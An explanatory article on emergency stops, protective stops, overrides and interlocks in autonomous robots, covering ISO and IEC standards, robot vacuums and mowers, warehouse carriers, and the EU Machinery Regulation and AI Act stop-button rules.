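# Human override and off-switches in autonomous robots, from home cleaners to weapons

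## What it means to stop, override or block a robot

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements, without a person steering each one. Examples range from robot vacuums and warehouse carriers to humanoids and some weapons. Any of them can choose badly, so designers add ways for people to halt the machine, correct it or block an action before it starts. The most familiar is the red button on a factory robot. The engineering rules for that button were developed mostly for machines that stay in one place, have a worker close by and do little harm once they stop moving. A drone in flight meets none of those conditions, and much of the difficulty with stopping robots comes from applying the same approach to machines it doesn't fit.

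This section distinguishes four kinds of control. An emergency stop is triggered by a person to avert harm, and the machine cannot restart until someone deliberately resets it. A protective stop is triggered by the machine's own safety sensors, and the machine often restarts by itself once the way is clear. An override is a human command that replaces the robot's decision, whether by halting the robot, redirecting it or handing the steering to a person. An interlock is a device or rule that prevents an action until stated conditions hold. For example, an interlock stops a microwave oven from heating while its door is open.

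### Where each control acts

A robot acts through a chain of steps. In an industrial robot, sensors send signals to a computer, the program there works out the next motion, and the computer sends commands back to the arm and its tool, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency. A robot that travels usually needs a map as well. A robot vacuum may measure the distance to walls and furniture, build a floor plan while working out its own position in it (simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM), plan a route and send current to its wheel motors. In a weapon, the chain can end in a launcher or a warhead, and the planning step may then include choosing a target.

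An emergency stop acts on the power that moves the machine. According to the manual for a robot arm made by ABB, the emergency stop takes precedence over all other controls and cuts all power to the robot except the circuits for releasing the brakes by hand, which people may need to free someone the arm has pinned. Without power, the motors can't carry out any motion the planner has computed.

A protective stop also acts on the motors, but no person has to notice the danger. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms that work beside people, lists light curtains (rows of light beams across an opening) and safety scanners as typical triggers. The robot may then resume automatically or only after a manual reset, depending on how the installer sets it up.

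Automatic restart saves time, but it has hurt people. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled that the robot could continue, and the robot resumed its program without anyone giving a start command. Its arm struck the worker. A stop that holds until a person releases it would have prevented this, as would padlocking the power supply off, the usual rule for maintenance work.

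An override enters further up the chain, at the planning step or at the commands that come out of it, as when someone presses "return to dock" or takes the joystick. The robot must still receive the command, process it and have the power to carry it out. An override can therefore do more than a power cut, but it can also fail in more ways. It also raises the question of whose command takes priority. Under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, only one source may command the robot at a time, and, as Universal Robots explains, the person holding the portable control panel can always take control back from outside software.

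An interlock automatically blocks a planned action under conditions set in advance. A gate in a factory fence can have a switch that keeps the robot from running automatically while the gate is open. OSHA also describes limiting devices, which stop a robot's arm at a set boundary independently of its programs, so a programming error cannot move the arm past it. A munition that cannot arm until it has flown a set distance from its launcher works on the same principle. An interlock's great advantage over a stop button is that it needs nobody's attention at the moment of danger, but it blocks only actions that someone anticipated.

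### The three stop categories

Stops also differ in what happens to the power. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, *Safety of machinery* (IEC 60204-1, 2016), sorts stops into three categories. Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, gives the definitions.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. The motors then coast to a halt, or a mechanical brake stops them, as Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains. Unplugging a desk fan is a category 0 stop, and the blades keep turning for a while afterward.

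Category 1 is a controlled stop in which the motors keep power while they slow the machine and lose it once the machine stands still. This is much like braking a car to a halt and then switching off the engine.

Category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on, like a car waiting at a red light with its engine running. A robot arm in this state holds its position under power while its controls check that it stays still.

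Cutting a robot arm's power as quickly as possible is not always the safest way to stop it. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as possible in a category 0 stop, so the arm can swing off its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path until it stops. But category 1 requires working drives, so Universal Robots uses it for the red emergency stop button and lists category 0 for faults and exceeded safety limits. ABB sets the emergency stop on its arm to category 0 by default, although its manual lists category 1 as the preferred setting.

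Protective stops happen far more often than emergency stops, and category 2 is useful for them because it leaves the power on. OSHA notes that this lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the switching hardware. If the arm moves during the standstill, the safety system stops it immediately.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so the motors always end up without power. This suits an arm with brakes in its joints much better than a machine that balances or flies.

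### What ISO 13850 requires of an emergency stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually cited as ISO 13850, sets the rules for the red emergency stop button. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and in every operating mode, and it must take priority over every other function, but it must not disable protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. After someone triggers it, start commands must have no effect until a person resets the device by hand, and the reset itself must not start the machine. Each button normally covers the whole machine, but ISO permits exceptions, for example where stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards.

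Two further clauses bear directly on autonomous robots. The first makes the emergency stop a complement to guards and sensors, not a substitute for them, so a manufacturer cannot make a dangerous robot acceptable just by adding a button. In Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024), three specialists from the sensor maker Sick quote the reason given in the US standard ANSI B11.19. A person has to press the button, usually in reaction to something that has already happened, so the device "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard".

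The other ISO clause requires a design in which the person deciding whether to press the button need not consider what will follow. A worker who has to wonder whether the stop will drop a load on a colleague will hesitate, and the hesitation may do more harm than the stop prevents. But a designer can meet this requirement only if stopping is reliably safer than going on, whatever the machine is doing at that moment. That is easy to ensure for a lathe, but not for a robot carrying a patient down a staircase.

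ISO 13850 exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, along with hand-held and hand-operated machines. If a standard for a particular kind of machine sets different rules, those rules apply instead. The designer of an exempt machine still has to find another way to address the danger.

ISO 13850 is a standard, not a law, but following it can help a manufacturer meet European law. According to the preface to the British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), once the European Union has listed the standard, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the emergency-stop requirement in the EU's Machinery Directive. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) repeals that directive, and Universal Robots gives 20 January 2027 as the date the new rules take effect. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, the proposal for the regulation excluded machinery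 built specially for military or police purposes, as well as household appliances already covered by EU law on electrical and radio equipment. Under those terms, the machinery rules would not cover an army robot and most likely would not cover a robot vacuum. In the United States, OSHA's *Robotics* lists general workplace rules that apply to robots but no standards specific to the robotics industry.

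### A separate channel, and a timer for silence

A stop that is only a message to the robot's planning software is cheaper, but it may not work if that software has failed. A frozen program cannot process the message, and a program working from a false map may process it wrongly. In Control Design, specialists from Sick similarly rule out touchscreen emergency stops because a screen can lose power or be reprogrammed, and because pressing it does not physically force an electrical contact open.

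Safety engineers therefore give the stop its own path to the motors. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, for example, requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Universal Robots uses two independent channels that monitor each other, so that no single fault can disable the stop. Standards grade this kind of reliability in "performance levels". A separate path may also help against intruders, since breaking into the planning software does not give them control of a hard-wired button. But a circuit that only cuts power has no information about where the robot is or what it is holding, so it stops the robot the same way on an open floor and at the top of a staircase.

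A robot that moves about cannot trail a cable to its operator, so it relies on radio. A broken radio link can look the same to the receiver as an operator who has sent no command. A watchdog timer on the robot detects a lost link. The operator's control unit sends a short signal at regular intervals, and each signal that arrives restarts the timer. If the timer runs out, the robot stops. According to the Sick specialists, IEC 60204-1 requires wireless control systems to check the link continuously or at suitable intervals, warn the operator when the signal weakens, and stop the machine once control has been lost for a period set in the risk assessment.

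With a timer of half a second, a robot moving at one metre per second can travel half a metre before it begins to brake. A much shorter timer stops the robot at every burst of radio interference, and users grow tired of the safety function. Engineers use the same device inside the robot, where the planning computer has to send a regular signal to a separate circuit, which stops the robot if the program freezes and the signal ceases.

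The enabling switch on a robot's portable control panel has three positions, according to Universal Robots. The robot can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

All these devices are designed on the assumption that a robot should stop when it loses its signal. If stopping would be the wrong response, designers have to specify another lost-link behaviour, such as circling or flying home.

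### In the loop and on the loop

How much a stop control must do depends on what the robot does when nobody intervenes. A robot with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while a robot with a human on the loop acts unless a person steps in. An operator holding an enabling switch is in the loop, since the robot moves only while the switch is held. Someone reading while a robot vacuum cleans is on the loop at most.

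If a person in the loop is slow, distracted or cut off, the machine does nothing, which in a weapon may mean that an incoming missile gets through. If a person on the loop is slow, the machine carries on, and a mistaken attack goes ahead. Having a person on the loop therefore depends much more on the stop control and the link to it. Neither term specifies how much a weapon decides for itself. The US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and this includes weapons that an operator can override.

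Civil law is moving towards on-the-loop supervision for some machines. According to HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, the new EU machinery regulation has a section on autonomous mobile machinery that requires a supervisor to be able to receive information about the machine remotely. The company discusses this requirement in relation to safe remote stopping.

### Four questions to ask of any robot

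Whether a stop control will work on a particular robot depends on who can reach the control, how much time they have, what the robot does when the link is lost, and what state the robot ends in.

Whether someone can reach an emergency stop depends partly on where it is. The Sick specialists put emergency stops at operator stations, at places where people load or unload the machine, and at entrances and exits where the risk assessment shows they are needed. This works for a machine that stays in place, but a mobile robot may endanger a passer-by who has no app or password and doesn't know where the button is.

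The European Commission wants emergency stops within quick reach because a split-second reaction may be crucial in an emergency. The person has to notice the danger, understand it, decide to act and press the stop, and the machine then needs some distance to come to rest. An emergency stop cannot prevent harm that happens before this sequence is complete.

A lost communication link is a problem only for robots that rely on one for control. A wired stop button on a factory arm avoids the problem almost entirely, but a remote operator may have no other way to control the robot.

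A robot should end up in a safe state, the condition its designers want it in after a stop or a fault. For the factory arm, this means standing still with the brakes on and the power off, and it can stay like that overnight. A humanoid may need to sit down first, and an aircraft may need to fly somewhere else before anyone can safely switch it off.

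## Robot vacuums and lawnmowers: stop controls in the home

A robot vacuum can stop safely almost anywhere by switching off its motors and staying on the floor until somebody comes home. Most of its safeguards work without a person, and several let it carry on by itself afterwards. A robot lawnmower detects obstacles in much the same way, but it has spinning blades, and the rules for stopping it are much more detailed.

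### What stops a vacuum

Most robot vacuums have similar safeguards. The bumper is a spring-mounted shell around the front that closes a switch when it presses against an obstacle such as a chair leg. The robot then stops, backs off, turns and drives on. Cliff sensors shine infrared light at the floor and measure how much comes back. Very little comes back at the top of a staircase, so the robot reverses and takes another direction. A black rug can absorb enough light to have the same effect. Both safeguards are protective stops with automatic restart, and they may trigger many times in one clean without anyone noticing.

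Each drive wheel on a robot vacuum hangs on a sprung arm, which the robot's weight pushes up into the body. If someone lifts the robot, the wheels drop and trip the wheel-drop switch, which stops the motors, including the brush motor. The robot usually stays stopped until a person restarts it.

The brush motor also has an overload cut-out. When a sock jams the brush, the motor draws more current, and above a set limit the electronics cut its power. Some models first run the brush backwards briefly to free it. If that fails, the robot typically stops, reports an error and stays off until someone clears the jam and presses start.

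The pause button is the closest thing to an emergency stop, since anyone in the room can press it. But on many models it only sends a message to the robot's software, and a second press restarts the robot, so it does not meet ISO's requirements for an emergency stop on a factory machine. The owner can also override the robot from anywhere with a phone app command such as "pause" or "return to dock". The robot then stays paused or docked until the next command or scheduled clean.

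A no-go zone works as an interlock. The owner draws it on the map the robot has built of the home, and the route planner leaves that area out. The robot keeps cleaning elsewhere, so it doesn't need to be restarted. The zone can fail if the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong.

An amendment to the IEC's vacuum-cleaner standard, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), brought robot vacuums under international rules. According to the published summary, a robot must stop moving if hazardous parts lose contact with the floor, and it must have protection against falling down stairs. Its thermal cut-outs, which switch off an overheating motor, must not reset themselves. Otherwise, the brush could restart when the motor cooled, while someone was pulling hair out of it. The IEC has since replaced this text with newer editions.

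So little is enough because a vacuum is light and slow. A robot of 4 kg moving at 0.3 m/s carries a kinetic energy of

½ × 4 kg × (0.3 m/s)² = 0.18 joules,

about as much as a 100-gram apple that has fallen 18 centimetres. If the bumper fails, somebody gets a tap on the ankle. Nobody has to react quickly either, since the robot covers only 30 centimetres in a second. Stairs are the exception. The same robot falling 2.5 metres down a stairwell would hit the bottom with about 98 joules, more than 500 times as much, so the cliff sensors matter far more than the bumper.

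### What the standard asks of a mower

SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the Slovenian edition of an amendment to the European standard for robotic mowers, allows a mower to hit an obstacle with up to 5 joules of energy, nearly 30 times the vacuum's figure. A 10 kg mower would reach that limit at one metre per second, but its blades are a greater danger than the impact.

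Every robot mower must have a stop button prominently placed on top, at least 35 millimetres across and partly raised. It must work with a push of 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3 kg bag. The button overrides all other controls and stops every moving part. To restart the mower, the user has to take two separate actions, enter a code of at least four characters, or press several keys in response to prompts. The button comes close to a factory emergency stop, except that the user has to walk up to a moving machine and bend down to reach it.

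Robot mowers usually run with nobody standing nearby, so the standard relies on sensors. If a lift or tilt sensor triggers, the blades must stop within two seconds. The mower may then try to free itself, but only in a different direction and with the blades stopped. According to the foreword to BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), the British committee voted against the original standard and considered the 60° angle at which the lift sensor operates excessive. BSI had to publish the standard anyway because it is a member of the European standards body.

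When the mower runs into something, its drive in that direction has to stop within a time

t = D / v,

where D is the distance from the mower's front edge to the nearest point of the circle that the blades sweep, and v is the speed of approach. If D is 20 centimetres and the mower moves at half a metre per second, the drive has 0.4 seconds to stop. The formula keeps the blades from reaching the spot where the front edge touched the obstacle. The blades may go on spinning while the mower backs away. They have to stop only if the sensor is still active three seconds after the collision.

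A mower must also stop if it loses a signal it needs to recognise the edge of the lawn. On many mowers, this signal comes from a boundary wire. After losing the signal, the mower may move no more than one metre, and its blades must stop within five seconds. Once it recognises its working area again, it may resume by itself after a start-up warning. SIST also requires that, after one type of fault in the electronics that stop the blades, the blades stay disabled until a qualified technician has repaired the machine.

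In one test that doesn't depend on sensors, the tester pushes a simulated foot towards the blades from all around the casing, tilting it by up to 15°. The push ends when the horizontal force reaches 20 newtons, the casing lifts or shifts, or the foot reaches the path of the blades. The IEC (2017) added a probe representing a standing child's foot when it revised the international mower standard. The current vacuum standard, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2026), generally doesn't account for children playing with the appliance.

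### Hedgehogs and the limits of the sensors

A casing that keeps out a foot may still ride over a small animal lying in the grass. To measure how often this happens, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, ran 18 models of mower into dead hedgehogs from Danish rescue centres. They tested each mower on four sizes of hedgehog in three positions (lying with its back or belly to the mower, and standing head-on), which made 12 runs per mower and 216 in all. The mower usually started three metres away so that it reached the hedgehog at full speed with its blades turning.

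No mower turned away before touching the hedgehog, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected the young hedgehogs under 200 grams. In 36 of the 54 runs with these young hedgehogs, the mower drove over the body without visibly injuring it because it was small enough to lie below the blades.

In 107 of the remaining 180 runs, the mower bumped the hedgehog and then changed direction, leaving at most a slight bruise. In the other 73, it kept going and drove over the body. The lift sensor should stop the blades when the front of the mower rises. The skin stayed unbroken in 28 of these 73 runs, but in 45 the blades injured the hedgehog, with damage ranging from small punctures to complete disembowelment.

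The backup fails in more than half the cases where it's needed, which makes it unreliable, at least for an animal the size of a hedgehog. The two-second limit may be part of the reason. Husqvarna told the researchers that its mowers have top speeds from 21 to 39 metres per minute. At the higher speed, a mower whose wheels keep turning travels 1.3 metres in two seconds, several times a hedgehog's length.

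Injury rates differed widely between models, even within one brand. Honda's Miimo HRM 3000 caused injuries in eight of nine counted runs, while its HRM 40 Live caused none in twelve. Mowers with fixed blades injured the hedgehog in 27 of 50 runs, compared with 18 of 130 for mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass.

In a follow-up study, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 models, some of them new, with hedgehogs in six positions. They found no convincing evidence that pivoting blades or any other technical feature made a mower safer, but only two of the 19 had fixed blades, so there was little to compare. The new models generally did less harm. One mower turned away without touching the hedgehog, but it drove over the body when the researchers repeated the run.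 They suspect that it had detected something larger in the background the first time, such as their camera.

Dead hedgehogs are an imperfect stand-in for live ones because they can't run away or tense their muscles. In *Facing Danger*, a companion study, live hedgehogs faced a disarmed mower. According to Rasmussen and colleagues' summary, they tended either to run away or to stand upright in its path. Flight would therefore save some but not all. The collision tests measure what happens once a mower reaches a hedgehog, but neither experiment shows how often that happens in real gardens.

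The researchers want the European standard to include a hedgehog test with 60 runs for each of two sizes of dummy. A mower would fail if any run ended in injury. The existing rules do little to ensure that mowers detect low obstacles. They allow a mower to use a contactless sensor to slow down before a collision if the sensor responds to a cylinder 40 centimetres tall, but a young hedgehog is only about 7 centimetres tall. For now, the researchers advise owners to mow only in daylight and to check the lawn before starting the mower.

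### Who else can command the robot

A command from a phone app often travels through the maker's server before it reaches the robot. Anyone who can send commands through that server has the same override as the owner, and the owner may not know this.

In 2024, intruders took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024), which drew on an investigation by ABC News in Australia. The intruders could drive the robots and watch through their cameras, according to Cyber Daily's *Robot vacuum cleaners yell racial slurs, chase pets after cyber attack* (2024). One robot chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles. In Minnesota, Daniel Swenson's vacuum shouted racist abuse and continued after he changed his password. PC Gamer reports that it stopped shouting only when he switched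 it off. Nobody seems to know how many robots the intruders reached, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*.

Ecovacs blamed the intrusion on credential stuffing, according to the summary in the OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). In credential stuffing, attackers try passwords stolen from other websites, so this explanation makes customers who reuse passwords partly responsible. It fits Swenson's case poorly, because a new password should normally shut out someone who has only the old one. Security researchers had also warned Ecovacs about serious flaws in its robots and app.

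The second case, from 2025, concerns the maker's own access. Harishankar Narayanan, an engineer, blocked his iLife A11 vacuum from sending usage data to its maker but still let it receive updates. A few days later the vacuum stopped working. It ran normally at the service centre but failed again at home. After the warranty lapsed, he took it apart and found a "kill" command in its log at the exact moment of the failure, Polskie Radio reports. When he reversed the command, the vacuum worked again.

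Tom's Hardware concludes that the maker disabled the vacuum because Narayanan had cut off its data. This is possible, but the conclusion rests on his reading of the log. An automatic rule that disables any vacuum that stops reporting could leave the same log entry as an employee's decision, and only iLife could confirm which it was. Such a rule would be a kind of watchdog, but it would respond to a loss of data that endangers no one in the house.

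The largest case came to light in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller and found that he also had access to nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could see their live camera images and maps and listen through their microphones, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) reports that the flaw also allowed remote control, and DroneXL (2026) describes footage of Azdoufal driving strangers' vacuums. He reported the problem to The Verge, a technology news site, which contacted DJI.

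DJI released updates, but some problems remained at first, including a way to view the video without a security PIN, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. DJI confirmed that it had paid a researcher a reward, but did not say for which finding. The researcher was reportedly Azdoufal, and the reward $30,000.

A hacker who drives a vacuum into someone's ankle can hit it with only a fraction of a joule. The cameras and microphones are the bigger problem, and stopping the motors doesn't necessarily switch them off, so a stranger may still be watching through a paused vacuum that is safe to walk past. Swenson kept his vacuum switched off in the garage.

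## Warehouse robots: the engineered emergency stop

A warehouse robot finds its way much as a robot vacuum does, by comparing laser measurements with a stored map, but it is far heavier and faster. A loaded carrier weighing 120 kg and driving at 1.5 metres per second has a kinetic energy of

½ × 120 kg × (1.5 m/s)² = 135 joules,

The warehouse robot's figure is 750 times the vacuum's, enough to injure somebody badly, especially against a wall or a shelf. The people around it are busy with their own work and may not be watching it. Manufacturers therefore calculate how often the stop circuit is likely to fail.

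### From the button to the motors

Omron, a Japanese maker of automation equipment, sells the LD series, low self-driving carriers that move goods around warehouses and factories. The manual lists six basic sources of an emergency stop. Three are visible from outside the robot, and others are internal functions or inputs for devices the customer adds. An Omron specification sheet lists one stop button, on the operator panel, and an option to add more to the structure that carries the load. Customers may need the extra buttons because a tall rack can put the panel out of reach of someone on the other side.

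Omron builds the main safety functions in hardware and uses firmware only for some diagnostics, so a crash in the route-planning software should not disable the stop. The emergency stop has two channels. In a typical two-channel circuit, pressing the button opens two contacts, each wired separately to a safety controller. The controller then opens two switches in the supply line to the motors, either of which can cut the power alone. If only one contact opens, the controller still stops the robot and keeps the power off until someone deals with the fault.

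The laser scanner is the other main way to stop the motors. It sweeps a beam across the area in front of the robot, measures the distance at each angle and compares the results with a zone stored in its memory. Anything inside that zone triggers a protective stop. According to Omron, this differs from an emergency stop only in how the robot restarts. Someone must press the ON button to restore motor power after an emergency stop, whereas power returns automatically after a scanner stop, with a two-second delay. Omron also requires a person to enable the motors at start-up and prohibits customers from bypassing this step.

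The difference exists because someone who presses the button may have seen a danger that the sensors missed, such as a load about to slide off, and the robot cannot detect when that danger is over. A scanner that has detected an obstacle can usually detect that it has gone. In a busy aisle this may happen dozens of times an hour, and a robot that needed a button press each time would be of little use. The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without anyone's intervention, provided that this does not create a hazard.

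However, the safety of automatic restart depends on what the scanner can detect. The specification sheet lists a 240° field of view for the front scanner, which leaves 120° behind the robot uncovered. Sonar sensors with a two-metre range face backwards, but Omron lists no safety rating for them. A scanner of this type also measures at only one height, so it can miss a shelf or a forklift's raised forks above its beam.

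After either stop, the robot stands still rather than falling over, as a humanoid might. A brake-release button on the panel lets people push the stopped robot out of the way. But a carrier can still stop in front of a fire exit or halfway into a lift. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an action midway can create risks of its own. He recommends withdrawing a robot's authorization at random points during tests and comparing its behaviour with a plan approved beforehand. Such a test might stop a carrier on a ramp, or with a crate half on the robot and half on a conveyor.

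### How often a stop may fail

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions in five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The main criterion is the average rate of dangerous failures, which are faults that prevent the function from working when needed. Faults that stop the robot needlessly do not count. Omron's figures for the LD series fall into the levels as follows.

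| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | LD functions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Switching on the charging dock (1.1 × 10⁻⁶) |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Detecting people by laser (6.33 × 10⁻⁷) |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Emergency stop (3.33 × 10⁻⁸), speed limits (3.3 × 10⁻⁸) |

A hundred robots running day and night accumulate 876,000 hours in a year. At Omron's rates, one would lose its laser detection of people about every 1.8 years, and one would lose its emergency stop about every 34 years. Either failure would hurt someone only if a person was in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault. These rates are calculated, not measured from failures of real robots.

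The laser detection is about 19 times as likely to fail as the emergency stop, although it provides most of the protection for people. A scanner contains many more parts than a button, which may partly explain the difference. The emergency stop, despite its better rating, works only if a person reacts.

Two channels reduce the failure rate only if something checks them. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, once in a million hours, and the controller tests both every T hours. The stop is lost only if both channels fail between two tests. The probability of this is about (λT)² per interval, which makes

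λ²T per hour.

The rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour with a test every 1,000 hours, but rises to 10⁻⁷ with a test every 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years of running. A fault in one channel can then go unnoticed for years, leaving the robot dependent on the other.

The formula assumes that the two channels fail independently. If 2% of failures affect both at once, because of water in the housing or a bad batch of switches, these shared failures add 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 20 times the rate achieved by frequent testing. More testing would then barely help, so ISO 13849-1 also calls for measures against common causes of failure.

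The standard classifies circuit structures into "categories", which are unrelated to stop categories 0, 1 and 2. The LD's emergency stop and laser detection fall under category 3. In a category 3 circuit, no single fault may disable the safety function, and the circuit should detect the fault where reasonably practicable.

Omron rated the LD series against EN 1525, a European standard for driverless trucks that ISO 3691-4 has since replaced. According to Texas Instruments (2025), a chip maker that promotes its radar sensors for these robots, ISO 3691-4 requires equipment that detects people in the robot's intended path and meets at least performance level d. The equipment must also comply with IEC 61496, the standard for devices that detect people without contact. The LD's laser detection reaches level d, but this doesn't show that the robot meets the rest of the newer standard.

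A performance level covers equipment failures, not setup mistakes. If a customer makes the scanner's zone too short, the scanner may work perfectly and still stop the robot too late. Omron accepts no responsibility for risks from customers resizing the safety zones. Its *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* warns that following every instruction doesn't guarantee that nobody will be hurt, and leaves it to the customer to take measures based on a risk assessment.

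### How far the robot travels before it stands still

The right length for the zone depends on the stopping distance,

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, t the time between detection and the start of braking, and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the result is

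d = 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.45 + 1.125 ≈ 1.6 metres.

These are example values, not Omron's. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the robot needs only about 0.5 metres to stop. If a heavy load or a smooth floor halves the deceleration, the stopping distance at full speed rises to 2.7 metres, and a zone set for an empty robot on a floor with good grip will be too short.

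The safety zone of the Omron OS32C, the scanner named in the LD-60 manual, can extend up to four metres. At that setting, the scanner can detect objects as small as 70 millimetres across, which is narrower than most adults' shins. Four metres is more than enough for the robot to stop before reaching a person standing still, but not a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed safety engineers commonly assume. If that person keeps walking from the edge of the zone, the robot will have slowed to about 0.26 metres per second when they meet. If the zone were only as long as the robot's stopping distance, the robot would still be moving at nearly 1.3 metres per second.

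A longer zone would protect more people, but the robot would stop for everyone who crossed the aisle well ahead of it. Many designers use two zones instead. In Texas Instruments' example, the robot slows down and gives a warning when a person is at a moderate distance, and stops when a person is close.

Neither zone prevents a collision if somebody steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead of a robot travelling at full speed. The robot would still be moving at about 1.1 metres per second when it reached them. Robots can avoid this by approaching blind corners slowly. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot stops within 28 centimetres.

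### Stopping by radio

A stop button on the robot is of little use to someone at the other end of the aisle, so a warehouse can give its staff radio transmitters with stop buttons. If interference blocks the stop command, the robot stops only when its watchdog timer runs out.

Suppose that the watchdog waits 0.5 seconds. In the worst case, the robot travels another

1.5 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.75 metres,

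so the stopping distance grows from about 1.6 to 2.3 metres. If the person needs a second to notice the danger and press the button, this adds another 1.5 metres, for a total of 3.8. The scanner needs no radio and no human reaction, and it would have stopped the robot in 1.6. The radio stop is therefore most useful for dangers that develop slowly or that the scanner can't detect.

The length of the timeout greatly affects the number of needless stops. Suppose the transmitter sends 20 messages a second and each has a 10% chance of getting lost. A timeout of 0.15 seconds trips after three lost messages in a row, which would happen about once a minute. A timeout of 0.5 seconds trips after ten in a row, about once in 18 years, but it lets the robot travel about half a metre further before stopping.

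Needless stops are more common in real warehouses, because radio messages tend to get lost in bursts, for example when a robot drives behind a steel rack. A one-second gap trips both timers. Each needless stop leaves a robot standing in an aisle, and if it counts as an emergency stop, somebody has to walk over and reset it. Where reception is poor, an operator can lengthen the timeout and slow the robots down. At 0.5 metres per second, a robot travels 0.75 metres during a 1.5-second timeout, the same distance it covers in half a second at full speed.

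The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time", but lets the manufacturer decide how long that is. It also requires that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation. For a warehouse carrier, stopping nearly always meets this requirement, and a timeout that is too short wastes working time but rarely endangers anyone.

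### What the Machinery Regulation requires from 2027

The regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". Such a machine must work inside an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

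The general section on stopping, which includes the rules for emergency stops, does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machines, though it still covers their other functions, such as operating a lifting arm. For self-driving robots, the law thus relies mainly on enclosures and sensors to prevent collisions. The LD has an emergency stop because EN 1525 requires one.

Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely without watching it constantly. The supervisor receives information from the machine, including alerts about dangerous situations that require intervention. The function may only allow the supervisor to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.

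The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while it carries out a remote order. If a supervisor presses start while a worker is kneeling in front of the robot, the scanner must still keep it from moving. A supervisor at a screen may have a poor or delayed view, so this rule probably protects the worker more than the remote stop does.

Two of the rules are awkward when a link fails. The first lets the supervisory function allow commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This is sensible for starting a robot, but the wording also covers stopping. Read literally, it would prevent a supervisor whose camera has failed from stopping the robot remotely, when that might be most necessary. The second rule forbids the machine to operate if the supervisory function is not active.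 This suggests that a robot should stop when it loses contact with its supervisor, although it is unclear from the text whether a brief loss of signal makes the function inactive.

The European Union's regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard, and a remote-controlled machine may respond only to its intended control units. A flaw like the one that gave a stranger access to thousands of home vacuums would be hard to reconcile with these rules. But the regulation most likely doesn't cover robot vacuums, so their owners may get no protection from it.

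The adopted text still excludes machinery built for military or police purposes, and it also excludes weapons. The European Union explains that it excluded weapons to avoid legislating twice on the same product, and refers to its firearms directive. That directive mainly concerns who may buy and own guns. It contains nothing like a supervisory function or a rule on lost signals, so the explanation makes sense for a hunting rifle but not for an armed robot.

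### The AI Act's stop button

Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

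Article 14 sets stricter requirements for human supervision than the Machinery Regulation does, but much looser ones for hardware. It doesn't require a separate circuit or a particular failure rate, and a command on a screen could count as "a similar procedure". That is enough for a system that sorts job applications, but a carrier weighing 120 kg needs a stop that still works after the screen has frozen.

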